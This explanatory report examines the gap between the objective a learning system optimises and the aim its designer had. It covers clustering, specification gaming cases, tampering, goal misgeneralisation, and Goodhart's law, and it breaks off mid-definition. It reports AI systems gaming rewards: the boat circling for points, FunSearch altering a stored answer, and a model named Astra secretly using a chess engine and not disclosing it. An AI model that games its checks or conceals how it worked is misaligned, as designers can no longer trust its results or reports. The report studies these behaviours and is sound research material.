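# Unsupervised machine learning and the gap between a stated objective and the designer's aim

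## Machine learning as the optimisation of a stated objective

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns a skill from data or from trial and error, without a programmer writing the rules for it. The programmer instead writes a formula that scores every possible result and a procedure that searches for results with better scores. For example, a designer can make a spam filter without writing a definition of spam, by collecting messages, counting each wrongly sorted one as an error, and having a computer adjust the filter until the count is low.

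The stated objective is the formula that the procedure optimises. The intended aim is what the designer wanted, such as an inbox that people can rely on, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Because the procedure uses only the formula, a result can score well and still fail to meet the aim. People may notice this when they check the results, but if nobody checks, it is much less clear how the system could detect that a high score came from the wrong kind of solution.

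### Objectives and search

Mathematically, a stated objective is a function that assigns a numerical score to each candidate solution. Search is any process that tries candidates and keeps those that score better. Researchers in different traditions use different names for the score.

An objective for which lower values are better is usually called a loss. Suppose a model predicts y as w times x, and the only data point is x = 2, y = 6. The squared error, (6 − 2w)², can serve as the loss. At w = 1 the loss is 16 and its slope is −16, so raising w lowers the loss. Moving w against the slope by a tenth of the slope's size gives w = 2.6 and a loss of 0.64. A second such step gives w = 2.92 and a loss of about 0.03. This is gradient descent, and neural networks learn by a version of it with millions or billions of numbers, called weights, in place of the single w. The *International AI Safety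 Report 2026* describes weights as the strengths of the connections between the network's processing units. Training adjusts them whenever the model makes mistakes.

In evolutionary methods, the score is called fitness. Someone could improve a paper plane by folding twenty, throwing them all, and making altered copies of the five that flew furthest. The distance flown is the fitness. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, does this with computer programs. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and uses a language model to rewrite some of the better ones, producing offspring. An evaluator, typically supplied by the user, scores the offspring, and the high scorers become the parents of the next generation.

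Turning an aim into a scoring function takes work. A mathematician might want a better lower bound on the number of equal spheres that can touch a central one in 24 dimensions. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve, gives a request of this sort as an example of a problem statement that often does not suit the system. The user has to supply a function that scores every candidate, and some candidates raise the score without solving the problem. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) states that AlphaEvolve "optimizes whatever objective is measured by the harness", the fixed program that does the scoring.

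In reinforcement learning, the score is a reward, a number that the learner receives after it acts, and the objective is to collect as much reward as possible over time. For example, a program that controls a lift might lose one point for every second that a passenger waits. It learns a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, such as "when empty, return to the ground floor". Returning has no immediate benefit, but the program loses fewer points when someone later walks in from the street. The objective therefore has to count the total reward and not just the next one.

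### Inductive bias

A score on past data does not determine what a learner should do with new data. Both y = 2x and y = 2ˣ pass through the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), but at x = 3 the first gives 6 and the second gives 8. A program that can only draw straight lines will answer 6, but that preference comes from the program, since both equations fit the two points equally well.

Such a built-in preference is an inductive bias. The idea goes back to 1980, when the computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias as any basis for choosing between generalisations other than their fit to the training examples. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) recounts his argument that fit alone is never enough to make that choice. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) adds his result that a learner with no bias cannot do better than memorising its examples, and notes that astronomers constantly rely on such biases,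 for example by assuming that the physics follows a power law when they fit one to measurements.

A bias can leave many solutions possible but favour some of them, even among those that fit the data equally well. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) calls this a "soft inductive bias". A program that could draw either curve above, but with a small penalty for bending, would have a soft bias towards 6. Mitchell's list of useful biases also included one based on the intended use of the result. This is unrelated to the data, so only the designer can build it in.

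### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Textbooks divide machine learning into kinds. The most useful question about each kind, for understanding the gap between objective and aim, is who or what decides that an answer is right.

In supervised learning, each training example comes with an answer, usually decided by a person, such as whether a message is spam or a scan shows a tumour. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Scientific Discovery* (Chang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as finding a mapping from inputs to answers with as little error as possible. The answers may be mistaken or the examples unrepresentative, but the output for every training example can be compared with a given answer.

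Unsupervised learning uses data without labelled answers. The program looks for structure, such as groups of similar items, unusual items, or a few underlying dimensions that account for many measurements. In their case study, Chang and colleagues group stars of the Milky Way by chemical composition, in the hope of finding stars with a common origin. They note that because the true groups are unknown, there is no target against which to measure accuracy, which makes it difficult to compare models. The program instead optimises a formula for good structure, as a substitute for the missing answers.

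Self-supervised learning takes its correct answers from the data itself. The program hides part of each example and predicts it from the rest. A language model, for instance, predicts each word of a text from the words before it, and the correct answer is the word the writer used. Graves and Clancy (2019), in *Unsupervised learning*, an explanatory article from DeepMind, count this as a form of unsupervised learning, and many researchers still do. The method is appealing because an example contains much more information than its label. A network that learns only to label a photograph "dog" may ignore the rest of what the photograph shows.

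In reinforcement learning, the standard is the reward, which somebody has to define. Graves and Clancy group reinforcement learning with supervised learning because a person designs the training signal in both. In their view, this means that the trainers set the limits of what the system can learn.

A current language model is trained in several of these ways in turn. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pre-training on an enormous body of text and other data, then fine-tuning on chosen datasets, then reinforcement learning. In one form of the last stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards follow people's preferences among the outputs. Another form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, suits tasks such as mathematics and programming, where outputs can be checked factually. The same set of weights is therefore shaped by the people who wrote the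 training text, the people who picked the datasets, human raters and checking programs.

### Two meanings of "unsupervised"

"Unsupervised" can mean that the data have no labels, or that no person judges a search's results. A system can have either property without the other.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was trained by reinforcement learning with a programmed reward. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the reward as the sum of two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for following the required format. For a mathematics problem, the model puts its final answer in a marked box and a rule checks it, so no person reads the solution before the reward is given. However, the correct answers were supplied in advance, so this is not learning from unlabelled data. Reinforcement learning of this kind is unsupervised only in the sense that no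 person judges the results.

Researchers differ on which training counts as unsupervised. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, reserve the term for reinforcement learning whose rewards need no human effort or known answers. By that definition, DeepSeek's training was supervised. *CPMobius* (2026) describes a checking function that returns 1 for a correct output and 0 for an incorrect one, with or without labels. If labels are available, the function compares the output with the known answer. Otherwise, it can compare the output with the model's most frequent answer, so the reward requires neither a known answer nor a human judge.

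This report uses both meanings, under different names. "Unsupervised learning" refers to learning from data without human-given answers. "A system without supervision" refers to a search, with or without data, in which no person judges the solutions. An astronomer who runs a grouping program and then studies the groups is doing unsupervised learning under human supervision. Both terms apply when a shop's software groups customers and sends each group a different offer before anyone looks at the groups.

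### Six points on a line

The standard small example of unsupervised learning is k-means, a method for sorting data into k groups. Take six numbers, 1, 2, 10, 11, 29 and 30, and ask for two groups. Each group has a centre, and the stated objective is the sum of squared distances from the points to the centres of their groups:

J = (x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + … + (x₆ − c₆)²

Here xᵢ is a point and cᵢ is the centre of its group. The search tries to minimise J by alternately assigning every point to the group with the nearest centre and moving each centre to the average of its group. Neither step can raise J, because a nearer centre gives a smaller squared distance and the average minimises the sum of squared distances within a group.

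A deliberately poor start, with the centres at 1 and 2, gives this run:

| Round | Groups | Centres after the shift | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | {1} and {2, 10, 11, 29, 30} | 1 and 16.4 | 621.2 |
| 2 | {1, 2} and {10, 11, 29, 30} | 1.5 and 20 | 362.5 |
| 3 | {1, 2, 10} and {11, 29, 30} | 4.33 and 23.33 | 277.3 |
| 4 | {1, 2, 10, 11} and {29, 30} | 6 and 29.5 | 82.5 |

In a fifth round no point changes group, and the search stops. On larger problems k-means can stop at a grouping that is not the best available. Here the result is easy to check, because the best division of points on a line cuts the line in one place and there are only five places to cut. The remaining one, between 29 and 30, gives 505.2, so 82.5 is the optimum.

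The formula does not include the purpose of the groups. Suppose the numbers are the positions, in kilometres, of six farms along a road, and a company wants to place two depots close to them. The optimum is then a sensible answer. If the company also wants each depot to serve three farms, it needs the division from round 3, which scores more than three times worse. Now suppose the same six numbers are concentrations of a pollutant in six wells, and the chemist thinks in ratios, so that going from 1 to 10 is a bigger change than going from 11 to 30. Measuring distance between the logarithms of the numbers reflects this and changes the optimum to {1, 2} and {10, 11, 29, 30}, which scores about 1.3, against 4.3 for the earlier optimum.

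Minimising J is not a useful way to choose the number of groups, k, either. The lowest possible J is 1.5 with three groups, 1 with four, and zero with six, where each group contains one point. Choosing k to minimise J would always put every point in its own group.

### What a person settles before the search starts

Someone therefore chose the squared distance, the scale and the number two before the program ran. Specialists in clustering, or sorting data into groups, have long argued that such choices are unavoidable. In *Clustering*, a 2009 draft that they revised and published in 2012, Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson hold that the same clustering "may be wonderful or terrible" depending on its use. They add that for any score that ranks one algorithm above another, one can invent a score that reverses the ranking. Some theorists have also proved impossibility results about clustering.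 *What are the true clusters?* (2015) attributes researchers' reluctance to state what kind of groups they want to a "misguided desire for uniqueness and context-independent objectivity", and asks them to disclose their decisions and reasons.

This argument has limits. Guyon and colleagues allow that estimating the probability distribution that the data came from may be independent of purpose. A person's choices also do not dictate the result. Nobody specified that k-means should cut between 11 and 29, and on data with thousands of dimensions the cut may surprise everyone involved. The argument therefore supports only the narrower claim that the standard for judging one grouping better than another comes from whoever sets up the search, not from the data.

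The purpose of a grouping sometimes provides a way to test it. Guyon and colleagues point out that if a company groups songs only to make its music recommender faster, it can measure how well the recommender works and ignore whether the groups mean anything. Exploring data in the hope of a discovery provides no such measure, and the researchers doubt that any mathematical loss could replace a person's sense of whether the result was useful.

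In scientific work, the choice of standard often begins with a single word. Chang and colleagues describe researchers who want to know which patient characteristics are associated with "vulnerability" to a disease. Someone must define vulnerability as a quantity before a program can search for these characteristics, and Chang and colleagues suggest time to death or level of symptoms. These measures could rank the same patients differently, so the researchers have to decide which is closer to what they meant.

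## The gap between what an objective says and what its designer meant

If researchers measure vulnerability by time to death, a program will search for whatever predicts time to death, regardless of what they meant by "vulnerability". The stated objective may then rank solutions differently from the intended aim, or score two solutions the same when one serves the aim better.

Two numbers define these cases. Let a be the highest score of any solution that achieves the designer's aim, and b the highest score of any solution that doesn't. If b is greater than a, the objective is misspecified, and a perfect search will return a solution the designer did not want. If a and b are equal, the objective underdetermines the solution, and something other than the score will determine which kind the search returns. The best score guarantees the intended result only if a is greater than b.

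Suppose a warehouse wants a robot to move parcels from the floor to the shelves. A camera watches the floor, and the robot earns a point for each parcel that disappears from view within an hour. This objective is misspecified:

| What the robot does | Score | Achieves the aim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Puts parcels on the shelves | 40 | Yes |
| Pushes parcels under the conveyor belt | 90 | No |
| Stands still | 0 | No |

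Now suppose the robot has to put fragile parcels on the lowest shelf, and earns a point for each parcel on the correct shelf. In the training warehouse, every fragile parcel has both a printed label and red tape, and no other parcel has either. This objective underdetermines the solution:

| Rule for using the lowest shelf | Score on 100 training parcels | Achieves the aim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The label reads "fragile" | 100 | Yes |
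| The parcel has red tape | 100 | No |
| Every parcel goes there | 30 | No |

Hiding parcels and sorting by tape are both exploits, since both score well and fail the aim, but they need different fixes. Training the first robot on more parcels will not help, because hiding them will always be quicker than shelving them, so the scoring has to change. For the second robot, a few training parcels with red tape and no label would be enough to distinguish sorting by tape from sorting by label.

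### From Wiener to specification gaming

The mathematician Norbert Wiener described this problem when few learning machines existed. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) discusses programs that learned to play draughts and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. Wiener expected that armies would one day train machines to conduct a nuclear war. Since nobody could collect enough experience of real nuclear wars, the machines would have to learn from war games. He warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, a machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation's survival.

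Wiener also gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, which bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. He retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death. Wiener concluded that we should be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we desire and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". He was writing about machines that act too fast for anyone to step in, a condition that people who quote him often leave out. A slow machine with a wrong purpose worried him less.

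Wiener's examples were hypothetical, but by 2020 Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues had collected about 60 real ones in *Specification gaming* (2020), an article from DeepMind. They define specification gaming as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". Many researchers call it reward hacking. People and animals do it too. Krakovna and colleagues compare it to a student who copies homework to get the right answers. Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, mention a dolphin in Mississippi that received fish for bringing litter to its handler. The dolphin hid litter in a corner of its pool and tore off small pieces to exchange for more fish.

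Rudner and Toner distinguish three levels of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the formula the designer writes, and the revealed specification is what the system does. The gap between aim and objective lies between the first two, but people usually discover it from the system's behavior.

### The Lego brick and the boat race

Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. Each attempt lasted 7.5 seconds, or 150 steps. Rewarding only a finished stack did not work, because an arm that moves at random almost never stacks two bricks and so has nothing to learn from. Popov and colleagues therefore added rewards for intermediate stages, called shaping rewards. In the published version,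 the arm earned 0.125 for getting its fingers around the brick, 0.25 for holding the brick at least 3 cm above the table, and 1 for completing the stack. Other rewards rose smoothly as the fingers approached the brick and as the brick approached its place on the stack.

The reward for height was a substitute for a reward for grasping, since it seemed that a brick could be 3 cm above the table only if the arm was holding it. But Krakovna and colleagues explain that in one version, the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. The arm tipped the brick over, which put the bottom face on top, and collected the reward without picking anything up.

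Krakovna and colleagues point out that a better description of the outcome would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick. Both conditions are easy to forget because any person would take them for granted. The flip was one of several such failures Popov and colleagues met while designing the reward. After they dealt with these, their trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

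The boat race comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the video game CoastRunners, most people understand the goal as finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI's researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a player with a high score would also finish the race.

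The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way. Even so, it scored on average 20% higher than human players. This was also higher than any boat could score by completing the course normally, so b was greater than a in the terms used above.

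The reward formula alone would not have revealed this. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of 26 cases of surprising machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) note that rewarding a player for collecting items along a path is a reasonable way to encourage the player to follow it, unless the items come back. They think the agent would probably not have learned to go in circles without the lagoon, or if the targets had been in slightly different places.

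### Where the gap comes from

The designer may leave a condition out of the objective. DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a controller to stabilize the plasma in a tokamak, a machine that uses magnetic coils to confine hot plasma for nuclear fusion. According to Martin Riedmiller, a lead researcher on the project quoted by Dharna and colleagues, the controller succeeded, but it used coils that the engineers had installed for another purpose, which put a lot of mechanical strain on the machine. Nobody had written a rule against this because a human engineer would have known not to do it. The physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again, and the team then removed the controller's access to those coils and retrained it.

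In other cases the designer cannot measure the aim and substitutes something measurable. Amazon wanted a program to pick out strong job applicants, but a company cannot tell from CVs who will do the job well. Rudner and Toner describe how Amazon's tool learned from the CVs of people the company had already hired, so it gave high ratings to applicants who resembled them. Most of those people were men, and the tool marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". Amazon's engineers noticed after several months. A designer may also need a substitute for an aim that is easy to measure but rarely achieved. Hardly any program completes the dungeon game NetHack, so researchers usually train on the game's score. Dharna and colleagues report that in a 2021 competition many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters.

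The measurement itself may be faulty. In an experiment published in 2002 and retold by Dharna and colleagues, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave, with a target frequency of 25,000 cycles per second. One circuit had almost perfect fitness, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was fluctuating rapidly. The circuit was a radio that picked up and amplified signals from nearby computers. These signals were steady enough to pass because the fitness function sampled the output for only two milliseconds.

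Sometimes the designer has not settled the aim. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) discusses attempts to remove bias from the word associations that language programs learn. One method removes the association between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female". A designer who asks only for "no gender bias" has not decided which associations are stereotypes and which are part of a word's meaning, so there is no complete aim for a formula to match.

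It is not always clear whether a fault lies in the objective or in the environment. Dharna and colleagues separate flawed rewards from poorly constrained environments, but call the boundary "necessarily fuzzy". In one simulated game of hide-and-seek, the playing area had no edges, and the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers then fenced the area and added a penalty for leaving it. Krakovna and colleagues count both rewards and environments as part of the task specification, which is sensible because a policy's score depends on both.

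Lawyers and economists have long dealt with similar omissions in contracts. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) give the example of an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The agreement states no exceptions, but neither party means that the seller must deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or that the buyer must pay for rotten peas. People leave terms out because they did not think of them, because writing them down costs too much, because no court could check them, or because they would rather decide later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find parallels to each of these reasons in the design of rewards, and conclude that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Later theorems on proxy rewards support this conclusion. A judge or a custom can supply the missing terms of a contract,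 but nothing similar exists for a reward function, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield would like researchers to build AI that can fill such gaps as people do.

### Failures that look similar

A search can fail simply because it optimises poorly. Popov and colleagues report that in some versions the arm held on to the brick and never stacked it, because it would lose the grasping reward before it began to receive the stacking reward. Under the published values, holding the brick earns at most 0.5 per step, or 75 over a whole attempt, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned over 100. If the early versions used similar values, the objective already favoured the intended solution, and the search got stuck before finding it rather than exploiting a flaw in the objective. A better search would fix this problem, but it would only make the boat circle more efficiently.

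Overfitting occurs when a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones of the same sort. A spam filter that has memorised its training messages is overfitted, and counting its errors on new messages will reveal this. The same check would not reveal the boat's problem, because the boat would score highly in every new race. Overfitting is closer to underdetermination, since the memorising filter and a good one may score equally on the training messages. But the designer can usually tell these two filters apart by testing them on data held back from training.

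Tampering with the reward means changing how the score is produced. *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose* (2024) distinguishes altering the reward function itself from altering the sensory input that feeds it, for example by jamming a detector so that it always reports success. The boat did neither, because it earned its points under the game's unchanged rules. FunSearch, a DeepMind system that evolves programs to solve mathematical problems, produced a clear case of tampering. Alex Novikov, one of its developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the system had found the correct answer in the computer's memory and altered it to make it easier to match. Krakovna and colleagues treat tampering as a separate problem because it violates the usual assumption that an agent's actions cannot affect the specification of its task.

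Goal misgeneralisation is harder to separate from the gap, because it can happen even when the reward is correct. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) study an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order it does not know. It gains reward for each correct sphere and loses reward for each wrong one. During training, another player, controlled by an expert program, visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. Shah and colleagues then replace the expert with a player that always takes a wrong order. The agent follows this player too and keeps losing reward, even though it can observe its past rewards. The reward was correct throughout, but the agent had learned to follow the other player instead of visiting the spheres in order.

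Shah and colleagues apply the term only to agents that remain competent. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place, which they class as a capability failure. An agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do more damage than one that is stuck. In the experiment, the agent lost a lot of reward by following the bad guide and would have lost almost none by standing still.

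Another experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how training conditions can lead an agent to learn the wrong goal. The agent gained a point for each apple it collected, lost one when a monster caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields made sense. In test episodes of 200 steps, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone and missed apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they did not make this mistake.

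When both goals score well in training, inductive bias and chance determine which one the agent learns. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore mostly a form of underdetermination. Evaluating the reward function in every possible situation would separate the two goals, but training uses only the scores from situations that occur. The agent can learn the wrong goal even if that goal scores somewhat worse in training. The agent in the apple experiment was never rewarded for picking up a shield, so training contained evidence against the wrong goal, but an agent with that goal still scored well enough.

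These categories overlap. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that a designer can specify a goal imperfectly and the system can then also generalise badly. It also classes reward tampering as a possible kind of goal misgeneralisation, whereas Krakovna and colleagues keep the two separate. A system that has learned to pursue the reward signal itself would behave well as long as doing the task was the only way to get reward.

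### Exploits and inventions

A surprising result doesn't show that something has gone wrong. In 2016 AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played the champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game was of a type that players learn to make on the third or fourth line of the board, but AlphaGo made it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the project, recalled in an interview that some players thought the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and experts now study it.

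Krakovna and colleagues put Move 37 and the flipped brick at opposite ends of a spectrum. In both cases a search found an unexpected way to a high score, and they attribute both to the same ingenuity. The specification was right for Move 37 but wrong for the brick. They add that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them". Dharna and colleagues likewise say that optimisation in general does not distinguish a brilliant insight from a clever loophole.

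The claim is true of the behaviour and the score alone, but it is too strong if it means that this is always a matter of opinion. Once someone has said that the red brick should be on top of the blue one, anyone can see that it is not.

Whether an unexpected solution is welcome depends on the designer's aim. Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. He calculated that, with the parts he allowed, it could reach at most nine dimensions of entanglement, but it reached ten. This was a reason to suspect a bug, yet after days of discussion Krenn found that the design was sound and used a technique from the 1990s that he had not known. He had wanted more complex entanglement, and the limit was only his mistaken belief about what was possible. The tokamak controller also did something that the experts thought impossible.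 The physicists agreed that it had found a new strategy, but they rejected it because they wanted to keep their machine intact. On a machine with sturdier parts, they might have welcomed the same policy.

Whether a behaviour counts as an exploit can depend on the designer's aim. Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to move forward in as many different ways as possible, sorted by how much of the time each foot touched the ground. They removed the usual rule that ends a trial when the robot falls, and expected that no gait could keep both feet off the ground all the time. The robot did so by falling over and propelling itself along on its hips. Dharna and colleagues call this an exploit, and it would be one for anyone who wanted a walking robot. But Batra and colleagues were looking for unusual gaits and had removed the rule to see what would happen, so the result has a good claim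 to be legitimate by their own aim.

### A chess test with an engine in reach

In these examples the designers knew what they wanted, at least once they saw the result. A chess experiment from November 2026 is harder to judge. It belongs to the same line of work as *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, in which Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues told language models to beat a chess engine, a program that calculates strong moves. They found that some reasoning models often hacked the test instead of playing normally.

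In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated Dean Valentine's later version of this test with OpenAI's model Astra. The instructions began "You are being evaluated on your ability to play chess" and added that the test would measure the model's ability to beat the best chess algorithms. Only a win counted. The model had access to a copy of the chess engine Stockfish, which the instructions neither mentioned nor forbade. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, winning 19 and drawing one, and never disclosed this in its final output.

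Hoang then changed the phrase to "your own ability" and linked it to a three-sentence definition that required the decisions under test to come from the model's own thinking. The definition did not mention engines or tools. Astra read it at the start of each of five games, left the engine alone and lost all five. Hoang next tried 41 shorter wordings three times each and tested the most promising ones in ten new games.

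| Wording | Games with engine use |
| --- | --- |
| "your ability" (original) | 20 of 20 |
| "your own ability", with the three-sentence definition | 0 of 5 |
| "your own reasoning", with no definition | 1 of 10 |
| A linked definition reading "Own reasoning." | 0 of 10 |
| A linked definition reading "Your own knowledge." | 3 of 10 |

The samples are small, but the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the definition had made no difference, the probability that all five games without the engine would fall in the second group would be 1 in 53,130. Five games are weaker evidence of how reliable the new wording is. Even if Astra used the engine in 45% of games under the definition, it would still play five in a row without it about once in 20 attempts.

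On one reading, Astra cheated, because a test of someone's chess ability normally means that they choose their own moves. A student who secretly used an engine in such a test could not excuse it by saying that the instructions did not forbid it. Hoang accepts part of this argument, agreeing that the original wording reasonably implies that the model should pick its own moves. Astra also did not mention the engine, which looks bad, although the instructions did not ask it to explain how it played the games.

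On the other reading, the instruction was ambiguous. OpenAI trained Astra to use tools, so its ability may be taken to include whatever it can do with the tools at hand, just as an accountant's ability includes using a spreadsheet. The instructions also set the goal of beating the best algorithms and gave no credit for playing well and losing. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) describes such ambiguity as a general feature of tasks set in ordinary language, which don't list every action that is allowed or forbidden. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) calls a prompt a "lossy projection" of what the user intends, because it leaves out constraints that the user took for granted. Hoang argues that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from knowingly breaking one, and that the drop in engine use weakens the case that the model knowingly broke a rule.

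Hoang's finding weakens the claim that a model recognises an exploit as such, but less than it might appear from the numbers. A definition can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can also make a rule that was already understood harder to ignore. Clearer rules reduce cheating even among people who understood the old ones. Both explanations predict what Hoang found, so deciding whether a model recognises an exploit requires other evidence.

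Whether Astra cheated is also a separate question from whether its solution was an exploit, because cheating depends partly on what the model understood, while an exploit, as defined here, depends only on the score and the aim. If the test was meant to measure unaided play, then winning with an engine was an exploit however Astra understood the instructions, because it scored 1 and failed the aim. The new wording did not close this gap, since a win with the engine would still have scored 1, but Astra followed the wording and gave up the points.

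In a reply to Hoang, Brendan Long objected that an experimenter can try dozens of phrasings and see which one works, but someone who gives a model a real task needs to know beforehand that it will do what they intend. That user gains little from the fact that a better wording existed.

### Whether there is always a fact about what the designer meant

Großmann doubts that the designer always means something definite, which the discussion so far has assumed. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word can refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that the person would have endorsed. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) likewise separates intentions from desires and values, and reports a fairly clear consensus among researchers that AI agents should not follow instructions extremely literally. Researchers agree less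 on what the agents should follow instead.

The tokamak example shows how the senses of what a designer meant can differ. No instruction ruled out the extra coils, and nobody had expected the controller to use them. But the engineers would have objected at once if someone had described the plan to them, so there was already a fact about what they meant before the experiment began, in the sense of what they would have endorsed. The same is true of the peas and the hurricane. People mean many things they have never consciously thought about, and asking them is often enough to find out what those things are.

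This test does not always give an answer. A person who set a chess test without thinking about engines might, if asked whether the model was allowed to use one, say "of course not", or might say that using one would be an interesting result. Two people who designed the test together might disagree, and the reply could also depend on how the question is worded. In such cases the aim was unsettled when the model acted, and anyone who later calls the result an exploit is deciding what the aim was rather than reporting it.

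Großmann warns that people can describe almost any harm as unintended unless they establish the designer's intention independently of the outcome. He compares this with negligence law, where courts judge an act by what people could have known at the time, and argues that designers should likewise settle the target in advance.

Some experimenters already do this on a small scale. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses deliberately specific definitions of hacking, because there is often "reasonable ambiguity" about whether a strategy counts. Its experiment on sycophancy used two definitions. The broad one covered any agreement with users for reasons other than truth, and the narrow one required that the model sort users by how trusting they were and answer them differently. The models' written reasoning revealed the hacking much less often under the narrow definition.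 Fixing a definition in advance makes such counts checkable, but the definition can still omit part of what the researchers mean by hacking, just as a reward can omit part of what its designer wants.

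## How search exploits an objective that scores the wrong solution higher

A misspecified objective does no harm until the search finds a solution that the objective scores too highly. A warehouse robot that earns a point for each parcel out of the camera's view may shelve parcels for weeks before it pushes one under the conveyor belt. Anyone watching during those weeks would think the scoring worked. How soon the flaw matters depends on how many solutions the search tries and how far the bad ones outscore the good ones.

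### Selection by score

Suppose every candidate has a true value, which measures how well it serves the intended aim, and a score, which is the true value plus an error. The values and errors are independent, and both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A search draws 1,000 candidates at random and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the winner scores about 4.6 but has a true value of only about 2.3.

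A candidate reaches the top partly because it is good and partly because its error happens to be large. Since the values and the errors vary equally, each contributes half of the winner's score on average. Choosing by true value would have produced a winner worth about 3.2, so the error leads to a worse choice. A bigger search still helps, since the winner among 50,000 candidates is worth about 3.0. With errors of this kind, a designer should search as widely as time and money allow.

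A few very large errors change this. Suppose one candidate in 10,000, on average, is an exploit with a score of 20 and a true value of −10. An exploit outscores every ordinary candidate, so the search selects an exploit whenever it draws one. The chance of drawing at least one among n candidates is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ.

| Candidates | Chance of drawing an exploit | Winner's average true value if exploits did not exist | Winner's average true value with exploits |
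| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 2.7 | −5.3 |
| 50,000 | 99% | 3.0 | −9.9 |

A designer who tests the proxy on 100 candidates will almost always get a good result and may well decide to trust it, but with 50,000 candidates the same proxy almost always produces an exploit. This search works best with around 200 candidates. The designer could not learn that from the scores, because the winner's average score goes up in every row.

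Gradient descent and evolution build each candidate from earlier high scorers instead of drawing candidates at random. They can therefore reach an exploit much sooner than a random search if scores rise steadily towards it, or miss it altogether if low scores surround it. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, and they note that using a loophole in the measure is often simpler than doing the task.

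Outside machine learning, people know this pattern as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) mentions universities that rejected their most qualified applicants to look more selective and raise their ratings. A low admission rate may be a fair sign of a good university as long as universities don't reject applicants to lower it.

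The numerical example suggests a more careful version of the law. When errors are well behaved, selecting for high scores makes the score overstate the value, here by a factor of two, but a higher score still tends to mean a higher value. The proxy becomes harmful only when the search is strong enough to find candidates with extreme errors.

Some experiments show the same rise and fall. Skalse and colleagues describe plots by two other research teams in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses. One of these teams, Pan and colleagues, built proxies by hand for nine settings and optimised them. Five led to reward hacking, but the other four did not, at least in the searches the team ran.

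### Hackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues wanted to know when a designer can optimise a proxy with no risk of making things worse. They consider reinforcement learning in an environment with a finite number of states and actions. Write J₁(π) for the total reward that a policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) for the total it can expect under the proxy, with later rewards counting for less in both. The two rewards are hackable, relative to that environment and a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ for which

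J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

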